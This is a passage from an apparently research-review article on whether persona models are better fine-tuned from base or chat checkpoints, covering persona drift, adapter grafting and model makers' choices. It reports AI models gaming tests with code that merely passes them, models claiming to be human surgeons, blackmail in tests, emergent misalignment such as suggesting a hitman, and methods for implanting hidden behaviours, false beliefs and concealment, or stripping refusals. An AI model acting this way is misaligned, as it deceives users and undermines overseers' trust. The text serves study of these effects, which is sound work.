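With the description in the prompt, all four models were about equally good at choosing the suitably cautious option. After training, without the description, the Gemma models did nearly as well as their prompted copies, while the Qwen models had improved much less. So models that could play a character when prompted did not always adopt it readily as a default.

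Qwen's weakness depended on the test format. When the researchers changed it, for instance by hiding a gamble inside a larger task, the best trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases, and each outperformed its prompted copy. The comparison with Gemma also depended on the amount of training. Gemma hardly changed over roughly the first 2 million tokens, then improved sharply, so if the researchers had stopped early, Gemma would have looked like the family that resists a new character.

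### Topics unlike the training data

A persona can also weaken when the conversation moves away from the subjects it was trained on. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured this in five chat models. They fine-tuned the models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, such as medicine, then checked how often the models behaved the same way on other subjects, such as home repairs.

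The two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope, b, measures how much of an increase on the training topic carries over to a new one. Suppose unsafe answers rise from 50% to 90% on the training topic, and the rate on a new topic starts at 20%. The rate on the new topic would then rise to about 47% if the slope were 0.6, or about 67% if it were 1.

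Rates of sycophancy were nearly equal on familiar and unfamiliar topics. Unsafe behaviour usually carried over less completely, so a model could give dangerous medical advice much more reliably than dangerous advice about home repairs. Answers without the trained behaviour were presumably closer to the original assistant's. The difference may be because chat training already encourages agreement with users but discourages unsafe advice. If so, a persona would spread more easily where it resembles the assistant.

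The choice of layers to train also affected the slope for unsafe behaviour. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. The size of the LoRA adapter made much less difference. A developer who wants a persona to appear everywhere may therefore want to avoid training only the final layers, although the choice of layers hardly mattered for sycophancy.

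For each pair of topics, the five models mostly fell along the same line, which suggests their starting checkpoints had a limited effect on how far a persona spread. OLMo-3-7B was sometimes an exception. When trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, it had a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. All five began as chat models, so a base model might follow a different line.

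### Changing the chat template

If a chat model associates the assistant with the marker that opens its turn, changing the marker might weaken the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tests this on models of up to 3 billion parameters. The researchers gave some of the models a set of values during pretraining by adding short first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents. They then trained all the models as assistants and replaced the special marker with the plain word "assistant".

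Refusals broke down in every model, including those that had learned the values in pretraining. But the models' choices in moral dilemmas and their answers to questions about their written principles barely changed. The researchers conclude that values are more deeply ingrained than refusals.

They measured the two behaviours differently, which may exaggerate this contrast. For values, they compared the probabilities of a few listed options, but for most of the harmful requests, they sampled five free-form answers and counted a failure if any complied. Still, the result agrees with Šekrst's finding that OLMo 2 described itself as an AI much less often without its chat template. A persona trained and used under a different template might therefore show fewer of the assistant's habits.

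Refusals also became less common after unrelated training. Fine-tuning the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. Persona training could similarly produce a character that keeps the assistant's style but not its refusals.

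### Chat models that stay in character

Chat models do not always revert to the assistant, even when a persona comes only from a prompt. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 chat models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model answered four questions about its expertise, such as how it had acquired its knowledge. With no persona or with an explicit AI assistant role, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of replies. When a prompt gave them the persona of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or small business owner, they did so in 36.2%.

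Some models playing the neurosurgeon claimed to have attended medical school and performed surgery for decades. Models acknowledged being an AI in 3.8% of replies to the opening question when playing the neurosurgeon, compared with 35.4% when playing the financial adviser. This fits what *The Assistant Axis* found, that models keep the assistant's AI identity more often in roles near the assistant. However, Diep's neurosurgeon prompt specified 25 years of experience at top hospitals, which may have made the human identity more convincing.

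Acknowledgements became more common as the conversation continued. The neurosurgeon averaged 24.0% over all four questions, so the last three must have averaged about 31%. Those three were about reasoning, limitations and how the speaker could justify its beliefs. Their subject may explain the increase better than the length of the conversation.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. In a separate run, the neurosurgeon persona acknowledged being an AI in 22.7% of replies. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised this to 66.6%, while telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%. The average rate across the four professional personas ranged from 2.8% in one model to 74.2% in another, and model size explained little of the variation. Researchers who compared a persona trained from a base model in one family with one trained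 from a chat model in another could easily mistake these differences for an effect of the starting point.

### Long conversations

Most break-character tests last one or two replies, but users may talk to a persona for hours. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) followed seven chat models through more than 100 rounds of conversation. System prompts told the models to play fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the computer HAL 9000. The researchers paused each conversation at ten points and asked the model the same test questions each time.

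The models gradually lost the characters' knowledge and style, and referred more often to being a language model. Their answers to personality questions became less like the characters' and more like those of the same model without a persona. They also refused harmful requests more often, as the model without a persona did. The conversations fit well within the models' context windows, so the original instruction remained available throughout.

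The decline was steeper when users asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe, than when they interviewed the character about itself. But long conversations can also push models away from the assistant, as emotional and philosophical discussions did in *The Assistant Axis*.

Drift can also begin much earlier. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

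A trained persona doesn't depend on an instruction at the start of the conversation, so it might last longer. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. The researchers trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to play therapy patients, students and conversation partners. Without this training, simulated patients with depression tended to recover suddenly after a few turns, which the researchers partly attribute to the cheerful manner that chat training encourages.

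They used reinforcement learning, with a judge model checking each line against the persona's description:

consistency = number of lines that fit the description / total number of lines

Training improved this score by 37.6% for patients, 20.6% for students and 58.5% for conversation partners, relative to the original chat model. The score stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. But the persona's description remained in the prompt, and the researchers had trained the model on the same measure they used to test it. When they generated conversations, they also replaced lines in which the model forgot its role, so the scores may miss the clearest cases of reversion.

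*Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) found that fine-tuning helped less over time. The researchers trained models on transcripts of real judges, councillors and school board members, then simulated whole meetings. For each official, a classifier was used to test whether the generated remarks could have come from that person. Nearly 60% of remarks from the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B models passed, compared with 38% from the prompted ones.

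The researchers then compared the first and last tenths of each meeting. The acceptance rate changed by 2 to 4 percentage points for the fine-tuned Llama models and 3 to 4 points for the prompted ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, it changed by 7 to 14 points after fine-tuning and 2 to 6 points with prompting alone. Fine-tuning made the officials more recognisable without making them more stable. But the models received only the latest 1,024 tokens of a meeting, so they never had a long conversation in context, even in the longest simulation.

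## Training on the base model and adding the update to the chat model

A developer who fine-tunes a chat model teaches it a persona while working against its assistant habits. Grafting separates these two tasks by training the persona on the base model and then adding the resulting weight changes to the chat model. The combined model keeps the conversational skill that makes chat models a popular starting point, but the chat weights were never trained on the persona data.

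### How grafting works

The weights of a grafted model are

grafted weights = chat weights + α × (trained base weights − original base weights)

where α is the strength of the update, normally 1. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.52 in the chat model, and persona training lowers the base model's weight to 0.47. The update is −0.03, so the grafted weight is 0.49 at normal strength and 0.43 at three times that strength. The addition is possible because the two models have the same architecture, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

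An earlier method, *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023), transferred chat training to a new base model by subtracting Llama 2's base weights from its chat weights and adding the difference to a base model trained further on Traditional Chinese. GPT-4 rated this model 7.37 out of 10 after fine-tuning, compared with 6.46 for a model that had the same fine-tuning but started its Chinese training from the chat checkpoint.

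In *Shadow-FT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead trained the base model on a task and added the update to the chat model. They expected this to work because the two models' weights are similar. For Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute differences between the weights add up to 1.6% of the two models' combined absolute weights. In their main comparison, this method scored higher on average over 19 benchmarks than fine-tuning the chat model directly, for all seven Qwen and Llama models.

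A grafted model is still a chat model. When the persona update is added at normal strength, the resulting weights are the same as those of a persona-tuned base model with the whole chat-training update added. Grafting experiments therefore show how a persona update interacts with chat training, but not how a persona-tuned base model behaves without it.

### Teaching a behaviour through documents

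*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of grafted character traits. Most of its experiments use synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers describe an alternative reality, have a language model write many documents that treat it as real, and train another model to predict those documents as in pretraining. The documents might be news articles, company messages or evaluation reports that describe an AI with a certain habit, rather than example conversations.

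Nutter and colleagues taught four hidden behaviours from AuditBench, a collection of models built for testing whether auditors can find such habits. The models learned to bring up animal welfare unprompted, to be optimistic with users who claim to be safety researchers at Anthropic, to write code that merely passes the given tests, or to promote themselves. For each behaviour, the researchers trained one LoRA adapter on the base model and another directly on the chat model, with the same documents. They then ran both adapters on the chat model and measured:

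- **Expression:** A judge model answers six yes-or-no questions about each reply to 200 requests designed to bring out the behaviour. One question is whether the reply goes beyond what a typical assistant would write.
- **Installed belief:** The documents mention invented companies, people and products. The model completes sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and the score is the probability it gives to "real" relative to the alternative.
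- **Separation of real and made-up things:** This is the average belief in real things minus the average belief in made-up things that do not appear in the documents. A fall means that the training has damaged unrelated beliefs.
- **Preference coherence:** The model chooses between pairs drawn from 500 items, and the researchers fit a statistical model to its choices. The score is the average of |2p − 1|, where p is the fitted probability of preferring one item to the other. It is 0 if every choice is a coin flip and 1 if every preference is certain.

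The table gives averages over the four behaviours, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| | Qwen3-14B, original chat model | Qwen3-14B, trained directly | Qwen3-14B, grafted | Llama 3.3 70B, original chat model | Llama 3.3 70B, trained directly | Llama 3.3 70B, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |
| Installed belief | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
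| Separation of real and made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Preference coherence | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |

Both methods instilled belief in the invented things about equally strongly, but direct training damaged unrelated beliefs much more. The directly trained Qwen models assigned a 55% probability to Harry Potter being real, compared with 25% for the grafted models and 1% for the original.

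The grafted models also showed the behaviours less than the directly trained models did. In Qwen, grafting increased expression of the behaviours over the original model by about 80% as much as direct training did, but in Llama by only about a third as much. The grafted Llama models had learned what the documents described but still mostly behaved like ordinary assistants.

### The trade between expression and damage

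Grafting might do less damage simply because it changes the model less. Nutter and colleagues note that stronger expression often comes with more damage, whichever method is used. A common precaution is to put a tag at the start of every training document, so that the model associates the content with the tag. Tagging reduced damage to unrelated beliefs but also lowered expression by about 10 points in grafted models and 13 in directly trained ones.

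In a separate experiment, the researchers taught Qwen3-14B false facts, such as that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Averaged over five such claims, direct training installed the beliefs more strongly than grafting, so the researchers used earlier checkpoints of the directly trained models to compare the methods at about the same strength of belief. Belief scores were then 84.2 for direct training and 81.8 for grafting, but preference coherence was 33.1 for direct training and 60.1 for grafting, compared with 65.3 in the original model. Weaker belief therefore can't explain most of grafting's advantage in this case.

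That comparison does not equalise behaviour. Nutter and colleagues came closest to doing so in an experiment where they chat-trained Qwen3-14B's base model themselves, on about 200,000 examples, and then added the animal welfare behaviour by updating all the weights. Direct training gave an expression score of 66 but cut accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 82% to 3%. A lower learning rate preserved accuracy, at 87% in a single run, but expression fell to 57. The grafted model scored 72 on expression and 65% on GSM8K, so it showed the behaviour more than the first directly trained model did and lost far less accuracy in mathematics.

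Grafting also gave slightly stronger expression than direct training in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model (54.3 compared with 50.3). Preference coherence was again higher with grafting (63.4 compared with 56.8). This was a single training run for one behaviour, but it shows that grafting does not always cause the large loss of expression seen in Llama.

The researchers used the OLMo-3-32B checkpoints to test how early an adapter has to be trained. They trained the animal welfare adapter on the checkpoint just before instruction tuning, and again after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and on the final model, then ran each adapter on all the checkpoints. Only the adapter trained before instruction tuning preserved coherence, and training after supervised fine-tuning alone was already too late. On the final chat model, preference coherence was 63.4 with the earliest adapter,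 61.3 with no adapter and between 31.9 and 44.2 with the later ones. The earliest adapter also kept nearly all of the separation between real and made-up things.

But the chat model also learned much less from this adapter. Its belief in the invented things rose only from 24.4 to 48.3, compared with 92.6 with the adapter trained on the final model. When the model answered in its own words, a judge found no sign of the belief after grafting, but found it in 90% of cases after direct training. The model may therefore have stayed coherent partly because the belief was only weakly instilled. The early checkpoint had also been trained on some assistant text, since the late phase of OLMo 3's base training includes instruction data.

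### A harmful persona

Nutter and colleagues also grafted a persona change learned from conversations rather than documents. They used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the original case, published in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, when a user said she was tired of her husband, a fine-tuned model suggested she hire a hitman.

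This can be understood as a change of persona because the model seems to learn what sort of character would give the harmful answers. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance for teaching, the broad misalignment did not appear. They suggest that the assistant's apparent intention matters more than the content of its answers.

For the grafting experiment, Nutter and colleagues used two existing datasets, one of bad medical advice and one of risky financial advice. They trained adapters on the base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B, using the same conversations and the chat model's template for both, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The resulting models answered eight harmless questions 100 times each. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored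 below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

| Training data | Trained directly on the chat model | Grafted, normal strength | Grafted, higher strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 15.0% | 0.13% | 15.8% (α = 3) |
| Risky financial advice | 17.0% | 0.0% | 12.2% (α = 2.5) |

At normal strength, the persona was essentially absent from the grafted models, appearing in 0.13% of answers, or about three in 2,400. At two and a half to three times that strength, it appeared about as often as in the directly trained model for medical advice and somewhat less often for financial advice.

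The grafted models remained about 90% coherent at these strengths. Turning up the adapter trained directly on the chat model reduced coherence much more. With the medical data, it fell below 80% at only 1.25 times normal strength. In the false-fact experiments, however, high strength quickly broke both kinds of model.

Too little training does not explain the missing persona. When Nutter and colleagues trained the base-model adapter for three passes through the data instead of one, the grafted model still showed no misalignment at normal strength. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that emergent misalignment appears late, after a model has nearly finished learning the narrow task, so one pass could plausibly have been too few.

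Schreiber and Goldstein also found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of the 12 open models they tested, so a result from Qwen3-14B may not hold for other models. Similar rates of misalignment also don't prove that the grafted and directly trained models have the same persona. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and finds that models with nearly identical overall rates can show substantially different kinds. In Nutter and colleagues' experiment, the two methods at least produced similar distributions of alignment scores and similar rates on individual questions.

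### Suppression or a poor fit

Two explanations are plausible for why the harmful persona needed extra strength. Chat training may have made harmful answers so unlikely that an update learned on the base model is too small to bring them back. Or the update may fit the chat weights poorly. Nutter and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they call a train–serve mismatch.

An adapter trained on the base model could fit the chat model poorly because its effect depends on the input to each layer. It adds γBAx to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input and B and A are the matrices learned in training. Chat training changes x, especially after the template's turn markers, which a base model has learned little about, so the same B and A can have a weaker or different effect.

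The misalignment rates alone can't separate these explanations. A rough calculation shows why, if each unit of strength changes the log-odds of a misaligned answer by the same amount. For medical advice, the grafted model's log-odds rise from −6.7 at normal strength to −1.7 at three times that strength, or 2.5 per unit. This implies −9.2 for the chat model with no adapter. The directly trained adapter reaches −1.7 in one unit, a shift of 7.5, three times as large. The base-model adapter may be less effective because it fits the chat weights badly, or because it learned a smaller shift, as the base model had no strong assistant habit to overcome.

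Nutter and colleagues report that the base-model adapter for financial advice was slightly larger than the directly trained one, judging by the size of its B matrix. This makes it less likely that training on the base model simply changed the weights too little. But size doesn't show what an adapter has learned. An adapter trained on a base model may use some of its capacity to learn the chat template and turn-taking, which add nothing once it is applied to a chat model.

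Better evidence for a poor fit comes from attempts to improve it. Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, still train on the base model, but weight each token of the training text by the probability the chat model gives it:

loss = −Σ q × log p

Here q is the chat model's probability for the token, and p is the probability from the base model being trained. Ordinary grafting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average on mathematics tests from 41.3 to 38.0, while GIFT raised it to 42.9. Taking q from the base model instead gave 41.0, so the chat model's guidance accounted for part of GIFT's improvement over ordinary grafting.

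However, GIFT would be an awkward method for training a persona. A chat model gives low probability to the words that make an innkeeper sound unlike an assistant, so GIFT's weighting would reduce their influence on training. The resulting adapter could fit the chat model well because it has learned less of the character.

The distance between checkpoints also matters. *Graft organisms*, a release of adapters from a related grafting project, reports that for OLMo-3-7B, an adapter trained at the end of main pretraining had essentially no effect on the chat model, while one trained after supervised fine-tuning worked as well as direct training. The earlier adapter may fit the chat model poorly. The assistant may also suppress the behaviour it adds, since only the later adapter was trained on a model that already had an assistant. Each adapter also comes from a single training run.

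The document experiments provide some evidence for suppression. If the update fitted Llama's chat weights poorly, both belief and behaviour should have been weak, but belief was at 97.8 and only expression was low. Nutter and colleagues then trained the models to conceal their behaviour, using some conversations that still displayed it. This reduced the gap in expression between the grafted and directly trained Llama models from 32 points to 2. The grafted models may already have learned the behaviour and needed only a little conversational training to show it. However, Llama's belief scores are too close to 100 to rule out a difference in strength, and in OLMo-3-32B belief was weak too.

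Wu, Yang and colleagues also attribute the difficulty of training chat models to "strong resistance from the instruction-following prior". When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, the chat version started with a loss 22.6% higher than the base version's and a gradient 3.25 times as large. But a large gradient means training is changing the model quickly, as in Ren's account of fine-tuning. By the end of training, the chat version's loss was only 2.4% higher, so most of the initial resistance had disappeared.

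How well grafting works may also depend on whether the new character agrees with chat training. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues used a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that Cho and colleagues had trained on documents about good values before chat training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model resorted to blackmail in 37% of tests without those documents and 31.5% with them, so most of the benefit had been lost. Grafting the same values on after chat training, at normal strength, cut the rate to 1.2%. An assistant's training already favours good behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the chat weights to suppress these values as they might suppress a harmful adviser. But the values came from documents and the harmful persona from conversations, which could also explain the result.

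The case for a poor fit is somewhat stronger. Nutter and colleagues say they saw the same mismatch with other conversational datasets but not with documents, although they give no details of those conversational datasets. Suppression could still contribute. A better test would be to train the base model on conversations with a harmless persona, such as an innkeeper, and add that update to the chat model. If the innkeeper also needed about three times normal strength to appear, suppression of harmful answers could not be the main cause. If it appeared at normal strength, the chat model's training against harm would be a more likely explanation.

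### The same harmful training without chat weights

To see what happens without any chat training, researchers have to question the fine-tuned base model directly. Betley and colleagues did this after fine-tuning the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the same insecure code. The base version responded to every question with code, so they placed the questions inside the code of a small web application. They also excluded answers that were harmless apart from containing insecure code.

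In this format, the base version gave misaligned answers at a high rate, higher than the chat version's. Chat training is therefore not necessary for the harmful persona to emerge, and it may protect against it somewhat. Each update was used on the model it was trained on, so a poor fit between update and model can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues caution that the difference may not hold for other models and formats.

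*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also finds signs that the pattern of misalignment begins before chat training. The researchers recorded the internal activity of pretrained and chat models processing the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. They could use either model's activity to predict how aligned the answers to those questions would be after the harmful fine-tuning.

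## Which starting point model makers choose, and why

Few makers of persona models publish a test of both starting checkpoints. Most explain their choice in papers, fine-tuning guides or model cards, which are the description pages on model download sites. These explanations reflect what makers expected from a checkpoint, which may differ from what a controlled comparison would find.

### Reasons to start from a chat model

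Model makers often start from a chat model because it is convenient. Raschka explains in *base vs instruct vs reasoning model* that base checkpoints are useful for further fine-tuning but awkward in a chat application, while an instruct model answers questions directly and uses its family's chat template. A maker who starts from a chat model can therefore use the training data to teach the character instead of turn-taking.

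Companies that provide fine-tuning tools give similar advice. *Model Lineup*, part of the documentation for Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, recommends base models only for research or for developers who run all of post-training themselves. It advises developers who want a model for a specific task or domain to start from one that is already post-trained. The company's later *Models & Pricing* page describes base models in much the same way. *Model Lineup* cites no experiment to support its advice.

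It is unclear how far such advice applies to a persona, which is not quite a task or a domain. In a Hugging Face forum thread about classifying text, *Base or Instruct version of LLM for fine tuning?*, one reply recommends the instruct version to most people who don't need "significant differences in alignment". Turning a helpful assistant into a villain arguably requires such differences, so a persona maker could read the reply as a reason to choose a base model.

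Some makers start from a chat model because they want to keep its abilities. *Impish Magic 24B*, a role-play and adventure model, was built from Magistral Small, a reasoning model that Mistral had already post-trained. Its maker trained it on 100 million tokens of new text and updated only selected parts of the network, hoping to change the vocabulary while keeping as much of the intelligence as possible.

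Latitude, the company behind the game AI Dungeon, has fine-tuned from both base and chat models. It built Wayfarer 12B from a base model, training it first on 180,000 instruction examples and then on text adventures. It built the later Harbinger 24B from Mistral Small 3.1 Instruct, rewriting the training data to remove common AI clichés. It then ran a round of DPO on preference data from its users.

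### The dataset-size rule

Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, gives the most specific advice in *What Model Should I Use for Fine-tuning?* It recommends a chat model for datasets of fewer than 300 rows and a base model for more than 1,000. Between those numbers, either can work if the data are good. Unsloth recommends a chat model for small datasets because it keeps its ability to follow instructions, which a small dataset could not teach.

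The same page generally recommends starting with chat models, because they need less data and work directly with conversational templates. It ends by suggesting that developers try both kinds of model when they can. Unsloth cites no test for the numbers 300 and 1,000, so they are best treated as one tool maker's rule of thumb.

The reasoning behind the rule is plausible, but the point at which a base model becomes the better choice should also depend on the model's size and what the data contain. It is unclear whether a row means a whole conversation or a single reply. This can change the count, since Naous and colleagues, for example, got about three training examples from each conversation.

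The nearest experimental evidence, a role-play study by Xu and colleagues, does not fit the rule well. With 12,525 conversations from books, more than 12 times the upper threshold, the model they trained from a base model still did worse than the one they trained from a chat model. It moved ahead only after they added 9,900 invented conversations. The two starting models came from different families, so the results can't be used to set a better threshold, but they do suggest that the kind of data can matter as much as the amount.

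Makers also ignore the rule in practice. *Impish Magic 24B* was trained on 100 million tokens, enough to fill 10,000 rows even at 10,000 tokens per row, but its maker started from a post-trained model.

### Reasons to start from a base model

The most direct reason comes from *spoomplesmaxx cardmaker v2*, a model that writes character cards, which are files describing a character for role-play software. According to the model card, its maker chose a base checkpoint mainly so that it would write villains in character, with "no disclaimers, moralizing, or assistant-voice leakage". The maker was trying to avoid both stock phrases and style residue.

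*Trouper-v2-12B*, a role-play model that started from Mistral Nemo Base, was made with a similar aim. According to its card, its character writing "sounds like writing — not like AI". But *Prima-24B*, a larger model in the same series that also started from a base checkpoint, has "a bit of AI-style writing", according to its own card. That style might come from its role-play data or from AI-written text in its pretraining corpus.

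Some makers who want to avoid an assistant's style still start from a chat model. The maker 0xA50C1A1 trained *Brightmere-8B* from Ministral 3 8B Instruct on a small set of human-written stories and selected synthetic text. The goal was to reduce "AI slop", a common name for bland or formulaic AI writing.

User comparisons are rare and informal. The role-play model Mullein has a base version and an instruct version. One tester quoted on the card for *MS 24B Instruct Mullein v0* leaned towards the instruct version but enjoyed how "unhinged" the base version could be. That fits the evidence that chat training narrows a model's range, but it is one person's impression.

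Makers who start from a base model often add some assistant training anyway. ToastyPigeon, a maker on Hugging Face, first trained Mistral Small 24B Base on 30 million tokens of stories by human writers, then taught it to follow instructions. The datasets listed for the model include a version of the WizardLM collection, where Hartford found refusals that began "As an AI assistant". This version's name indicates that someone removed near-duplicates, but that alone would not remove the refusals. The second stage could have put back some of the assistant behavior that the maker avoided by starting from a base model.

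### Control over the whole persona

Starting from a base model also lets a developer decide how the finished model should treat its users. Nous Research wants its Hermes models to adopt the user's values. It states this aim in the model card for *Hermes 4 14B* and cites a low refusal rate as evidence of success.

In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe training models of three sizes on about 5 million examples. The smallest started from the base version of Qwen3 14B, and the others from Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, apparently also the base versions. The researchers note that they also started Hermes 3 from Llama 3.1, but they do not compare this choice with starting from a chat model. Nous Research also started *Hermes 4.3* from a base model, ByteDance's Seed 36B.

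To measure refusals, Teknium and colleagues wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, such as suicide and self-harm, where refusing raises the score. The table compares Hermes 4 14B with Qwen's own chat model of the same size.

| Score on the refusal test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
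| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 | 23.4 |

Both models come from the same base model, so their later training must explain the difference. This shows that a developer who controls all of post-training can change how often a model refuses. But Hermes might have scored about as well if it had started from Qwen's chat model, since 5 million examples could override a lot of earlier training.

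The researchers also noticed that Hermes 4 stayed in fictional roles with fewer disclaimers than models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. When they replaced the word "assistant" in the template's turn marker with "me" and added a suitable system prompt, Hermes often spoke as a peer and gave even fewer disclaimers. This agrees with Šekrst's finding that OLMo 2's tendency to call itself an AI depended on its template. The researchers based their observations about Hermes on reading sample outputs and give no rates.

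Hermes is still a general-purpose assistant. Its training data include reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1, so it learned from another assistant's writing despite starting from a base model. The training also took a lot of computation. It covered about 56 billion tokens in total, roughly three passes through the data, and took 4,454 hours of processor time on Nvidia B200 chips for the 14B model and 71,616 hours for the 405B. Thinking Machines recommends a base model for this kind of full post-training, but a maker who wants only one character can manage with far less training.

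### The case for base models in simulating people

*User Simulation via Language Models*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, makes the fullest argument for base models. It argues that simulating a person and being a good assistant are different problems. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text by an enormous number of people, so the model can write in a "mixture of voices". Assistant training then concentrates probability on one helpful, polite speaker. On this view, many failures that researchers attribute to language models in general are failures of chat models told to play a human.

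The dissertation tests this on seven pairs of base and chat models with five collections of conversations. One test compares how surprising a model finds human text with how surprising it finds its own. The measure is the natural logarithm of perplexity. A model that had learned to write exactly as people do would find both kinds of text about equally surprising. These are the results for Reddit conversations:

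| Average surprise per token | Human text | The model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 2.37 | 2.85 |
| Mistral Small 24B, chat | 2.60 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 2.59 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3 14B, chat | 4.45 | 1.19 |

The base models predicted human text better than their own, whereas the chat models, especially Qwen's, predicted human text worse than their own. This supports the claim that chat training moves a model away from ordinary human writing. The base models did not match human writers exactly either, because their own text was too unpredictable.

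Another test used conversations in which one person has a private list of preferences for a trip. Chat models playing this person expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message on average, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for real people. In one example, the other speaker asks how the traveller is doing. The real person and the base model just answer, while the chat model also asks for places with outdoor seating.

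In one test, however, the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B was closer than the base version to human speakers in how often it asked for information, supplied it or performed other conversational acts.

These experiments tested prompting, not persona fine-tuning. The author gave the base models only the conversation to continue, and told the chat models to simulate a user. Naous and colleagues found that fine-tuning removes nearly all of a chat model's extra tendency to leave the user's role, though less of its assistant-like style. The dissertation therefore makes a stronger case against prompting a chat model to play a person than against fine-tuning one.

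It also proposes a "tandem" model, in which the base model writes several possible replies and the chat model chooses one without editing it. On Reddit conversations, this kept nearly all the variety of the base model's writing. A maker could use the same arrangement with a persona-tuned base model, letting a chat model reject incoherent or unsafe replies.

### The safety cost of a base start

A base model has not had the training that teaches chat models to decline harmful requests. Naous and colleagues warn that this is probably true of the Llama checkpoint they fine-tuned to make UserLM-8b, so their model may produce toxic language more readily than an instruction-tuned one would. They did not test for toxicity. Microsoft released the model for research and advises against commercial use without further testing.

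Betley and colleagues' comparison of Qwen's base and chat versions suggests the same thing, but the result may not apply to ordinary conversation or harmless personas.

A chat model's refusals may not last through fine-tuning. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, even training on chemistry weakened them until the researchers mixed some of the original safety data back in. Makers who choose a chat model for its safety training therefore still need to test the finished persona, just as they would if they had started from a base model.

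For some personas, a base model's lack of safety training is part of its appeal. A realistic simulated customer should sometimes be rude, and assistant training discourages rudeness. The same rudeness would be a serious fault in a character that talks to the public.

### Two small role-play models

The model maker Felladrin has published small role-play models from both kinds of starting point, with unusually frank accounts of their faults. *SmolLM2-135M-Heretic-RP* started from a chat model whose refusals someone had already removed, and *Minueza-3-95M-RP* from a base model that Felladrin had trained from scratch. In the first model's card, Felladrin calls the starting chat model "base", another ambiguous use of that word.

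| | SmolLM2-135M-Heretic-RP | Minueza-3-95M-RP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Chat model without refusals | Base model |
| Parameters | 135 million | 95 million |
| Further training | 10.6 million tokens of role-play, instructions and fiction | 123 million tokens of role-play, fiction and web text, then 9 million of chat |
| Failure to hold a character | Answers as a generic assistant and drops traits | Often gives different characters the same voice and drops traits |
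| Memory of earlier turns | Limited | Forgets names within a few exchanges |

The failures suggest that each model reverts to its earlier training. The chat-start model returns to the assistant persona, while the base-start model tends towards a single undistinguished voice. But Felladrin blames the models' small size, and no one has tested whether larger models from the two starts would fail in the same ways.

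Both cards include a sample in which a user asks Iris, a cheerful librarian, for a book about the old harbour. The chat-start model answers as Iris and calls the harbour one of her favourite places to read. The base-start model writes something like a tourist brochure, with advice on wandering for hours, and never mentions a book. The chat-start model sounds more like the character on this one prompt.

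The comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint, because the models differ in size, pretraining and the way Felladrin generated the samples. They also differ greatly in general ability. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the chat-start model scored 44.2 on a sample of 500 questions and the base-start model scored 29.9 on the full set. Random guessing would score 25.

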